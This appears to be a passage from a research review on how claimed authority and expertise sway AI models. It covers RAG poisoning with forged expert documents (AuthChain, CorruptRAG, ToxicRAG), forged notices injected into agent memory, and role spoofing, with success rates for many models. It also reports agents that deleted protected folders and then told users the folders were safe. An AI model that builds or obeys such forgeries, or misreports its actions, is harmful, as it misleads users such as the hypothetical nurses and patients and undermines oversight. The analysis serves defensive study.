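These cases show that attackers consider the pretext worth using and that it has sometimes come just before a success, but not how much it contributed. The espionage group might have done as well by splitting up the tasks and claiming nothing, and a company that studies misuse sees more of the pretexts that worked than of those attackers abandoned after one try. The hacking-competition excuse is particularly awkward for developers because Campbell and colleagues' students truthfully gave the same explanation.

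### The cost of refusing everyone

Many people who ask risky questions have good reasons. A toxicologist needs to know about poisons, and a hospital pharmacist may urgently need to override a dose alert. A model that ignored what users say about themselves and refused anything risky would prevent false claims of a profession from working, but it would also refuse these people.

Models already refuse a good deal of ordinary professional work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused to diagnose standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and to answer questions from medical licensing exams. Anthropic has described a filter for biological information that could help someone make a weapon, but the refused questions did not involve such information. The cause of the refusals is unclear.

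Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design, some about ordinary human proteins and others about dangerous toxins and pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating the dangerous requests from the harmless ones, though six models refused more often.

Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% fell under a single reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that something between the user and the model was producing standard refusals. If so, claiming a profession would have little effect, because no model would be weighing the claim. Consistent with this explanation, changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 points in two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points in three models from other companies. For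 the main test, Weidener and colleagues left out an instruction telling the model it had deep expertise in biosafety, because they feared it would make models more permissive.

Whether to act on a claimed profession depends on the stakes as well as on how many claimants are genuine. Let *g* be the share of people sending a given message who are genuine, *B* the benefit of helping a genuine one, and *H* the harm of helping an impostor. Helping is worthwhile on average if

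*gB* > (1 − *g*)*H*, or equivalently *g* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

If helping an impostor with the dose alert does four times as much harm as helping a pharmacist does good, the assistant should help only when *g*, the genuine share of those who claim a job, is above 80%. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask are staff, that half of the staff mention their job, and that one in five of the other people falsely claims to have one. Then *g* is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.06), or 85%, so the assistant should help people who claim a job.

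Anyone can claim a profession, so impostors will do it once they notice that it works. When all of them make the claim, the genuine share among claimants drops to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 54%, and the assistant should refuse. That share is also below the initial 70%, so stating a profession now counts against the user. This could explain the students' experience, although Campbell and colleagues' data don't show that the models reasoned this way.

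### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to handle such cases. It generally favours judgement over fixed rules. It reserves firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. It also rejects the idea that refusing is the cautious default, stating that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

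The constitution accepts that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm. This is the calculation above, with *H* allowed to be enormous. In one example, which could come from the invented hospital, Claude may give more latitude on maximum medication doses when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people pose as doctors to get around its rules.

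OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by channel, so someone who types "I am your developer" as a user still has only a user's authority, whether or not the model accepts the claim. This is a good solution to the problem Abbas and Xu raise because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to spot impostors.

Ranking instructions helps less when a user claims to be a doctor, because "I'm a physician" is information about the user rather than an instruction. That information might make an otherwise doubtful request reasonable. OpenAI's guidance that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the conversation holds for such claims, but it doesn't settle how much weight they deserve. Anthropic's approach does address this, but it requires the model to estimate who is likely to be writing, which the model may do badly.

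Both approaches work better when someone other than the user supplies the evidence. A company that runs a vetted-access programme can check a researcher's employer before the conversation starts, and a hospital can tell its assistant that all its users are clinical staff. The hospital's assurance is usually correct, and a model would be right to give it more weight than a stranger's word. But it also helps an impostor at an unlocked ward terminal, because his claim to be the consultant on call fits what the hospital has told the assistant.

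## How does a forged expert document mislead a retrieval system?

A forged document misleads a retrieval system if the system retrieves it for the attacker's chosen question and the model then relies on it over the other documents and what it learned in training. Copying the wording of the question is usually enough to get the document retrieved. Naming an institution and giving a recent date seem to help mainly by making the model more likely to rely on it. In laboratory tests, a single planted document has often produced the attacker's answer more than half the time.

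### Being retrieved and being believed

Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital asks for the drug's maximum daily dose and the assistant retrieves five documents. The pharmacy committee's guideline, a ward protocol and a drug reference sheet all give 10 mg. A fourth document covers missed doses and gives no limit. The attacker planted the fifth, a notice that the committee has raised the limit to 20 mg.

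The retriever, the program that picks these five, typically converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the retriever scores each document by how closely its embedding matches the question's and returns those with the highest scores. The score measures relevance, not truth, so a notice about the maximum dose scores well whether or not the dose it states is correct.

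Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called the two hurdles the retrieval condition and the generation condition. With one planted document, the attack success rate is roughly

*P*(retrieved) × *P*(believed, if retrieved).

If the retriever returns the notice 90% of the time and the model relies on it in 80% of those cases, the attack works 72% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts of their attack texts separately, using Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The retriever always returned texts that contained only the question, but the system gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. The retriever missed about half of the passages that supported the false answer without repeating the question, so this version succeeded 69% of the time. Putting the question before the passage raised success to 97%.

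### From five planted documents to one

The 97% success rate came from planting five documents for each question in a collection of nearly 2.7 million. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on the second dataset, HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 91% of the time on the third, MS-MARCO, which uses Bing searches and web pages. All three figures are for PaLM 2, an old Google model.

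The system retrieved five documents per question, and on Natural Questions about 96% of them were the attacker's, so the model rarely received a correct document. In the hospital, this would be like giving the assistant five forged notices and no guideline. The attack is serious, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would favor a forgery over genuine documents. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone can outweigh a better source.

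*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) repeated the attack with one planted document per question. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell to between 52% and 69% on four GPT models. The paper also examined the five genuine documents that the retriever returned for each of 50 questions. For most of these questions, fewer than three of the documents supported the correct answer. A single forgery may therefore compete with only one or two documents that support the correct answer, even when the model receives five documents.

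### Presenting the right answer as out of date

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one document, which describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. One version uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose. Across three datasets and four GPT models, the two versions succeeded 84% to 98% of the time.

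CorruptRAG's advantage is that its planted text explains why the other documents disagree, and it doesn't need to name an institution. Three documents contradict the planted notice if it gives only a limit of 20 mg, but if it adds that the limit used to be 10 mg, the same documents support its account of the old limit. This may be why a defence called correct knowledge expansion reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

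The attack also exploits an assistant's sensible habit of accepting an official update that contradicts older documents. Dose limits change, and when a real committee changes one, its notice may at first be the only document in the store with the new figure. An assistant that always followed the majority would give the old limit until someone had revised most of the other documents. A forged update can have the same text as a genuine one, so an assistant can't tell them apart by careful reading alone.

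### AuthChain and the authority sentence

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, added institutions. Their attack, AuthChain, builds one document in three stages:

1. A language model works out what kind of answer the question calls for, which people or things it names and how they are related. It then writes a short passage supporting the false answer.
2. The model checks whether the passage covers all those names and relationships, and revises it until it does. This produces a self-contained chain of evidence.
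3. The model chooses an institution suited to the subject and writes a sentence in which that institution confirms the false answer, with a recent or near-future date.

The third stage draws on Cialdini's work on authority. For the hospital, it might produce a sentence saying that a national medicines agency confirmed the 20 mg limit this year.

These sentences can be crude. In one printed example, the question is which French ace flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*, and the correct answer is Charles Nungesser. The planted document credits Georges Guynemer, who died in 1917, ten years before the flight, and adds that an aerospace federation will confirm the claim in 2025.

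Chang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each dataset on six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. AuthChain's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. They also planted the evidence chain and the authority sentence separately. The table shows the average success rate across the six models and, in brackets, the share of planted documents that the retriever returned.

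| Planted document | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 59.5% (100%) | 44.8% (93%) | 56.2% (97%) |
| Evidence chain only | 72.5% (99%) | 56.7% (89%) | 61.8% (93%) |
| Authority sentence only | 77.3% (99%) | 58.0% (68%) | 55.2% (65%) |
| Full AuthChain | 87.0% (98%) | 81.5% (91%) | 77.8% (94%) |

On Natural Questions, the authority sentence alone did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG, but the retriever failed to return it for about a third of the questions. Dividing the attack's success rate by its retrieval rate gives a rough measure of how often a retrieved document misled the model. On the three datasets, this is 78%, 85% and 85% for the authority sentence; 73%, 64% and 66% for the evidence chain; and 89%, 90% and 83% for the full document.

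Once retrieved, a single sentence with an institution's backing was nearly as persuasive as the whole document on two datasets and slightly more persuasive on Natural Questions. The evidence chain seems to have helped mostly by getting the document retrieved. This calculation is approximate, because the retriever may have returned the short sentence for the questions where the competing documents were weakest.

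It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the institution. The authority sentence also gives a date, repeats the false answer and includes as many of the question's key terms as possible, any of which might have contributed. A better test, which Chang and colleagues didn't run, would replace only the institution with an unknown person. Mammen and colleagues' results suggest that this change would matter, at least when the endorser is a relevant specialist.

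### One forgery against several genuine documents

Chang and colleagues also tested whether authority helps a forged document when genuine documents outnumber it. They used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, so the false answer had to overcome the model's own knowledge as well. They made one set of forgeries by changing the answer in genuine documents, and a second set by also adding AuthChain's authority material. The table shows average success on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

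| Share of documents that were correct | Plain forgery | Forgery with authority |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 32.2% | 60.9% |
| Two-thirds | 12.8% | 45.3% |
| Three-quarters | 9.0% | 45.3% |

This is the best evidence that borrowed authority helps with the second hurdle. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, authority raised the forgery's success rate fivefold, and on GPT-4o from 2.5% to 46.1%. Adding more correct documents kept weakening the plain forgery, but once they made up two-thirds of the total, adding more did not change the average success rate of the forgery with authority.

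The authority material again repeated the false answer, so some of the gain may come from repetition within the document. Even with this material, the forgery failed more than half the time when correct documents outnumbered it. In the hospital example, three of the four documents that give a limit are correct, so these results suggest that the planted notice would have a little less than a 50% chance of misleading the system.

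The evidence chain can help genuine documents too. Chang and colleagues rewrote 323 correct documents in this form and mixed them with false ones. The three models' average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1% when half the documents were false, and from 72.8% to 83.2% when three-quarters were false. A pharmacy committee could therefore make its real guideline harder to displace by stating the drug, the patient group and the maximum dose together in one passage instead of spreading them over several pages.

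### Making the model compare its evidence

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are methods for making retrieval systems less sensitive to bad documents. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents lead to its answer. AstuteRAG has the model compare the documents with its own knowledge and answer from the information that seems more reliable. The table shows AuthChain's average success on the six models with each method.

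| Dataset | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 87.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% |
| MS-MARCO | 81.5% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 41.0% | 29.2% |

Both methods cut the attack's success by roughly half or more, but that is still far from enough protection for a hospital. With AstuteRAG, average accuracy on the three datasets was 77% to 88% without an attack and 53% to 63% with one. Results also varied widely by model. On Natural Questions with AstuteRAG, AuthChain succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 11% against DeepSeek-V3.

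AstuteRAG did much better against PoisonedRAG, limiting a single planted document to 15.7% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on each of the other datasets. Chang and colleagues suggest that the institutional endorsement stops the model from relying on its own knowledge. That is plausible, although AuthChain was also the stronger attack without a defence. AstuteRAG has a further weakness for the hospital, because a model may have learned a common drug's usual limit in training but can't have learned a local policy that the hospital has never published.

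*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported lower success rates for AuthChain. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 58% of the time on Natural Questions, 63% on HotpotQA and 33% on MS-MARCO. Chang and colleagues had reported 76%, 85% and 79% for the similar Llama 3 8B, also without a defence. AstuteRAG reduced the later figures to 13%, 26% and 12%.

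Differences in scoring probably explain part of this gap. Chang and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a response that mentioned it only to reject it would also count. Zhao and colleagues used another model to judge whether the response endorsed the false answer, and found this judge 98% accurate in a manual check of 150 decisions. They were also comparing AuthChain with their own attack, so they had less reason to make AuthChain perform as well as possible. The true rate for this kind of model may well lie between the two sets of figures.

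### A story of change, with institutions to back it

Two later attacks combine CorruptRAG's claim that the accepted answer is outdated with AuthChain's use of institutions. One is *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the forged document first gives the accepted answer, then describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and finally attributes the false answer to several institutions, 15 by default. A language model checks whether the document produces the intended answer and revises the document if it doesn't.

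With one planted document per question, the ToxicRAG attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. It matched or beat every other attack Lu and colleagues tested, including AuthChain, by up to 11 points.

ToxicRAG's lead is weak evidence that it is the better attack, because Lu and colleagues ran each test only once, on small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They also report a second set of runs in which Llama 3 8B, with apparently the same settings, scored 71% on Natural Questions instead of 88%. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack in any test.

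The document collections were also small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 forgeries, so nearly half of the collection was forged. The MS-MARCO collection had over 9,000 genuine passages, and the attack did worst there. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Lu and colleagues expanded the collection to 100,000 documents and reported that ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of CorruptRAG's template version.

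Lu and colleagues also varied the number of institutions from 5 to 25, which made little difference, so a forger may gain nothing from a long list of endorsements. But the experiment didn't include a document with one institution or none, so it can't show whether the first few names helped.

Zhao and colleagues' attack, MONOLOGUE, tells a similar story. It accepts the standard answer as historically correct and then describes an official correction, such as a newly discovered archive record. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 82% of the time on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but only 40% on MS-MARCO. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they removed parts of the story to see which ones mattered. These are the results on Natural Questions:

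| How the document treats the correct answer | Without an invented correction | With an invented correction |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention it | 55% | 60% |
| Denies it | 64% | 73% |
| Accepts it as the earlier answer | 65% | 82% |

A bare false statement succeeded 55% of the time, two-thirds of the full attack's success rate. Much of the danger therefore comes from the system accepting any relevant document, even one that cites no institution and tells no story. Inventing a correction added only 5 points when the document ignored the correct answer, but 17 when it acknowledged that answer as the earlier one. An official correction is presumably more convincing when the reader knows what it corrects. Acknowledging the correct answer also worked 9 points better than denying it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

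MONOLOGUE also starts by asking the target system which institutions and records it trusts, then uses the replies to write the forgery. It scored 9 points higher than a version that skipped the questions on Natural Questions and 5 points higher on HotpotQA, but 1 point lower on MS-MARCO. None of these differences was statistically significant. An attacker apparently doesn't need to find out which institutions a particular system trusts, because a generally plausible one works almost as well.

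### Adding a reranker

Many commercial systems add a reranker between the retriever and the model. A retriever compares embeddings computed separately for the question and each document, which is fast but crude. A reranker processes the question and a document together and scores the document's relevance. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the retriever fetch 100 documents and the reranker select the five most relevant.

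Yang and colleagues trained the reranker only on harmless documents, yet it stopped most of the older attacks. With five planted documents per question on Natural Questions, the success rate of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0% for the template version and from 85.0% to 27.2% for the rewritten version. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. The researchers also added the user's question to every candidate document before reranking. This removed the advantage of planted documents that already contained the question, so it may explain part of the drop.

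In a stronger attack, a language model writes the forgery under four rules: state the answer at once, use an authoritative tone, give supporting context and stay on the subject. These forgeries succeeded 63.0% of the time against the reranker. If the attacker can also run the reranker, software can raise the document's score by changing about 1% of its characters. This increased the success rate to 72.2%. With only one planted document, the rate was 58.6% on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

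An authoritative tone may therefore help a forgery get retrieved as well as believed, since rerankers seem to score text higher when it resembles an encyclopedia. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the four rules separately, and stating the answer at once could easily matter more. The character changes also leave visible errors, such as stray punctuation inside words. A pharmacist who opened the document would probably notice them, but the nurse wouldn't, because she sees only the assistant's answer.

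The system in this experiment was also weak before any attack. With the reranker, it answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions correctly, and the strongest attack reduced this to 10.4%. Many of the attack's successes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another. Yang and colleagues didn't test AuthChain or ToxicRAG, so it's unknown how well a reranker would stop a document that relies on a named institution.

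### How far do these results apply?

Most of these experiments used 100 questions per dataset, although Yang and colleagues used 500. With 100 questions, a measured success rate of 82% could reflect a true rate from about 73% to 88%. Chang, Zhao and their colleagues also reused the questions and false answers that Zou and colleagues prepared, so their results don't come from independent samples of the questions people ask.

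Success rates may also include questions that the system would have got wrong without an attack. Zhao and colleagues checked this for MONOLOGUE by looking at questions that Llama 3.1 8B first answered correctly. The attack succeeded on 78.8% of these in Natural Questions, 77.9% in HotpotQA and 37.9% in MS-MARCO. These are in effect flip rates, and they are close to the overall success rates, so questions the model would have got wrong anyway don't seriously distort the results.

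In every experiment, the attacker knew the question in advance. But when Chang and colleagues reworded the questions after planting the documents, AuthChain's success usually changed by only a few points, so the attacker doesn't need the exact wording. An attacker who wants to change a dose limit can easily guess roughly what a nurse will ask. Conversation before the question had a larger effect. After three rounds of related discussion, AuthChain's success on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that this discussion may have supplied evidence for the correct answer.

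Most of the models tested are old or small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues did include the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a 2026 model, and AuthChain succeeded on it 63% of the time on Natural Questions, 75% on HotpotQA and 30% on MS-MARCO, so newer training hasn't removed the problem in small models. None of these experiments tested a leading commercial model from 2026. Gemini-3.1-Pro almost completely resisted the "verified source" note, which suggests that the best models could behave quite differently.

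The researchers also used fixed collections, where nobody reviewed new documents or later noticed and corrected suspicious ones. If a hospital controls who can add documents to its store, an attacker needs an insider or a stolen account to use any of these techniques.

### Forged expertise on the open web

A system that searches the web has no such control over what it reads. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish false news or set up a website. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But a web page competes with far more material than a document in a hospital's store does, and a search engine has to rank the page highly before a model reads it.

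Subjects that few people have written about are probably the easiest targets. In Chang and colleagues' mixed-document test, the success rate of even a plain forgery rose from 9.0% to 32.2% as the share of correct documents fell. On an obscure subject, there may be no correct page, so an invented institute could be the only apparent expert, and the model may lack the information to reject its claims.

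People already build such sources for human readers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) covers two campaigns, as OpenAI described them in October 2026. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

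These results show that false credentials got past editors and attracted officials' attention, but not that any AI system retrieved the articles or repeated their claims. Still, a published article carries the news outlet's name as well as the invented journalist's, and most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested preferred newspapers to individuals as sources.

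## How does injected text pass for someone an agent should obey?

Injected text can claim to come from a person in charge, such as an administrator, or it can imitate a message from the agent's own user. Claims of authority have often got models to do what an attacker wanted, but in the most detailed experiment, a request that claimed no authority frequently worked as well or better. Imitating the user has worked more reliably. In one set of simple tasks, five of six leading models carried out the forged request more than 98% of the time.

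### Claiming an office and imitating the user

In the invented hospital's forged transfer letter, an order to raise the dose appears under a physician's name. A model may recognize that the order is part of a letter and still obey it because of the name, even though the instruction hierarchy gives letters no authority.

The attacker could instead write the end of the letter so that the model mistakes it for the nurse's next message. Edelman and colleagues point out that this attack, called role spoofing, exploits the hierarchy rather than bypassing it. The model should obey the nurse, so if it follows the hierarchy faithfully but mistakes who is speaking, it will do what the attacker wants.

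### A note from the organising committee

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in long documents that they gave to models. The models had to review a research paper, screen a CV, summarise an email thread or review a code change. An attack succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, marked the candidate as qualified, put the attacker's link in the summary or approved the code.

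The comparison covers six simple attacks. The plainest states only the demand. Three others each add one element, which is a line break, a claim that the original task is finished, or an order to ignore earlier instructions. The fifth combines all of these. The sixth attributes the demand to someone in charge, such as a conference's organising committee or an IT administrator. The table shows success rates on 100 synthetic documents per task.

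| Model and task | No attack | Plain demand | Combined tricks | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, paper | 2% | 48% | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, CV | 5% | 12% | 18% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, email | 0% | 1% | 3% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, code | 27% | 27% | 34% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1, paper | 1% | 59% | 60% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, CV | 5% | 18% | 29% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1, email | 0% | 0% | 2% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1, code | 27% | 30% | 41% | 86% |

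The version with claimed authority did best or tied for best in every row, often leading by a wide margin. On some small open models, it could not beat the plain demand. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, followed the plain demand every time on papers and CVs.

However, the versions differed in more than the claimed title. In the paper-review task, the plain demand is one short sentence, while the committee's note is more than 100 words long. The note praises the paper, invents prizes for it, treats acceptance as already decided, warns the reviewer that refusing would break the conference's rules, answers possible objections and gives the required score three times. A fair control would keep all of that and remove only the claim that the note comes from the committee.

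The authority version's advantage over the combined tricks also nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues used real documents. The authority version succeeded on 42% of CVs and the combined version on 40%. On emails the rates were 100% and 93%, and on papers and code both always worked.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, the authority version succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% with no attack. But these averages don't separate the effect of the title from the effect of the rest of the note. Liu and colleagues also left out agents that use tools, so their results cover only what a model writes about a document.

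### Requests in an administrator's name

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested agents' actions. They built teams of four agents for work in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and attacked them in six ways, with 50 cases of each. In the impersonation attack, a phrase added to the user's own request attributes the request to an authority, such as an administrator. The table gives success rates averaged over ten models for each of three ways of organising the team.

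| Attack | Central coordinator | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Direct order to ignore earlier instructions | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Instruction hidden in tool output | 27% | 56% | 52% |

The other three attacks, which worked through compromised agents, succeeded less than half the time on average.

Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that agents prioritise instructions from perceived authorities, but their figures don't establish this because they never had the user request the same harmful action without mentioning an authority. Directly ordering the agent to drop its earlier instructions, with no claim of authority, worked about as well in two of the three setups. Success rates differed more between text the user typed and text hidden in tool output. This suggests that how the text reached the agent mattered more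 than the authority it claimed, although the attacks also asked for different things.

The models are also old by now (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, among others). A claim of authority in the user's message is closer to a false claim of profession than to injected text. A test of injected authority must place the claim in something the agent reads other than the user's message.

### One forged notice

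In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested a forged notice on an agent that manages files. The agent had a tool for deleting files and a memory containing notes, including one to preserve a project folder. Leong added the forged notice to this memory. It was labeled top priority in its header and ordered the agent to delete that folder. The system instructions told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. The deletions were simulated.

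When the injected text included a header claiming authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each called the delete tool in all 150 trials. When Leong removed the header but kept the order to delete, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials. The claim of authority therefore added 100, 64 and 38 percentage points in this arrangement.

A second control complicates this. Leong replaced the forged notice with a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no role or priority and explained that the folder held old scratch files. All ten endpoints tested (models accessed through a particular online service) deleted the files, in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six, including GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, obeyed the colleague more often than they did a forged notice, which they followed in 0 to 40 trials.

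The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the casual request gave a reason and, in this version, no stored note protected the folder. It still shows that these models acted on an unverified note without any claim of authority. Leong likewise attributes much of the 100% rate to a readiness to act on whatever is in memory.

For some models, an obvious claim of authority even seems to work as a warning. In a further test, Leong varied the wording of the order to GPT-5.5:

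| Wording | Deleted files |
|---|---|
| Forged override notice | 0.0% |
| The same notice without its header | 0.0% |
| Calm request claiming no authority | 84.0% |
| Polite notice from an infrastructure team | 80.7% |
| Wording that takes the authority for granted | 98.7% |
| Claim that others already agree | 100.0% |

The polite claim of authority worked no better than the calm request without one. GPT-5.5 seems to have refused the override notice because of its capital letters and urgent style, rather than because the orders came from a stored note. Similarly, stating their authorisation made refusals more likely for Campbell and colleagues' students.

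### When a claim of permission does matter

Leong's results suggest that claimed authority helps most when it can claim to lift a restriction. In another experiment, the system instructions gave the agent read-only access, and the user explicitly asked it to delete files. Leong varied only the note in the agent's memory. When the note said that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the agent deleted the files in 53 of 150 trials. It never deleted them when a note of equal length gave an operational reason for the deletion, or when there was no note.

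GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of those 53 deletions, one in every trial. GPT-5.1 made the other 3 in 50 trials, and GPT-5.5 made none. The finding is therefore mostly about one small model, but it makes sense, because a colleague can give a reason for an action but only someone in the right position can give permission. In the invented hospital, an attacker gains nothing by signing as the medical director if the assistant already acts on every transfer letter. The signature helps if the assistant's rules allow only the director to approve doses above 10 mg.

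### What counts as obeying?

One notice that works every time is weak evidence about forged notices in general, so Leong wrote 50 others that varied in tone, claimed source and length, and tried each one ten times on each of 29 endpoints. Excluding errors left 14,294 trials. The average rate of obedience was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on what counted as obedience.

The lowest figure uses the rule Leong fixed in advance, which counted a deletion only if the agent named the protected folder. But none of the 50 notices named a folder, so the agent had to choose one, and it usually chose the parent folder. Deleting the parent would normally delete the protected folder too. Counting those cases as well gives 12.9%, and counting every deletion, whatever its target, gives 20.2%.

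The middle figure is probably the best guide to the harm, although Leong chose that rule after seeing the data. It also averages over very different models, since 13 of the 29 endpoints exceeded 5% and eight never obeyed. The rate without a forged notice was 0.08%, but those trials had no stored order to delete anything, so the difference combines the effect of authority with the effect of being told to delete something.

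Users who relied on the agents' reports might not have noticed the damage. Two other models judged 1,647 replies from trials in which the agent had deleted the parent folder. In 62% of the replies, the agent reported a deletion but stated or implied that the protected folder was safe.

Far fewer agents obeyed when the system instructions explicitly prohibited deletion. With 50 new forged notices and 15 models, the overall deletion rate was 1.76%, and 12 models deleted nothing. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132 deletions. Leong also changed the notices and the arrangement of the messages, so the prohibition may not explain the whole drop.

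### Models that resisted

No Anthropic model obeyed an overt claim of authority in more than 2,400 of Leong's trials. In another 300 trials, raising the claimed rank through five levels made no difference to two models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the files 69.3% of the time when Leong put the order to delete them third in an ordinary list of tasks, and it also obeyed the casual colleague. Its resistance seems to apply more to conspicuous claims of authority than to instructions from memory in general.

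GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.7-Flash also stayed at zero when Leong reworded the notice to sound routine. But a zero doesn't always show resistance. In one arrangement, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview ignored every forged notice but also carried out none of the 50 deletions the user had authorised.

The same model's behavior can also vary widely between tests. GPT-5.5 deleted nothing in response to the main forged notice, but it deleted files in 28 of 150 trials in a later experiment and in all 150 trials of a third. In the third, the forged record was in a user's message instead of the agent's memory, which may partly explain the result, although the wording also differed.

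More troublingly, models may recognise a forgery and obey it anyway. Kavathekar and colleagues saw this in some of their tests, including one in which an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them. Leong's October 2026 correction suggests that this is uncommon. When Leong told the models to analyse the forged record before acting, they deleted files in 509 of 3,000 trials, and the judges found that the model had stated doubt in only 25 of those replies. An earlier analysis had counted far more because it searched for words such as "fabricated", which also matched replies in which the model found no sign of fabrication.

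Leong worked alone, has not released the data or code, and accessed the commercial models through a gateway that doesn't confirm which version answered. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the general pattern that the wording and placement of a forged order can matter as much as its claimed rank.

### Mistaking a document for the user

In role spoofing, the attacker doesn't need to claim a credential, because the user already has the authority the attacker wants. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argued in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the underlying error is role confusion, in which a model can attribute text to a sender because of the text's style, whatever the role label says. For example, some models mistook a user's message for their own reasoning when it was written in the style of that reasoning.

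Edelman and colleagues, who credit others with the idea, studied text in tool results that imitates the user. Their forgeries copy the style of a user's request and the formatting markers that separate messages. A model could in principle tell the copied markers from genuine ones. To test whether models do, the researchers compared each forged request with the same request from the real user.

The experiments used two sets of tasks. The office tasks come from AgentDojo, a public test in which some of the attacker's requests are obviously malicious, so the fairest measure is again the ratio of the forged message's success rate to the real user's. In the second, simpler set, the attacker's task comes from the same pool as the user's. The user might ask the agent to add a meeting to the calendar, while the attacker forges a message asking it to forward an email.

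| Model | Office tasks, real user | Office tasks, forged user | Ratio | Simple tasks, forged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
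| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | not reported | 98.5% |

In the office tasks, the forged user was more than 90% as effective as the real one for four of the six models. Opus 5's ratio above 100% is within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 obeyed the forged user noticeably less often than the real one, so they may have distinguished the two to some extent, but this hardly helped them in the simple tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted somewhat in the simple tasks but hardly at all in the office tasks.

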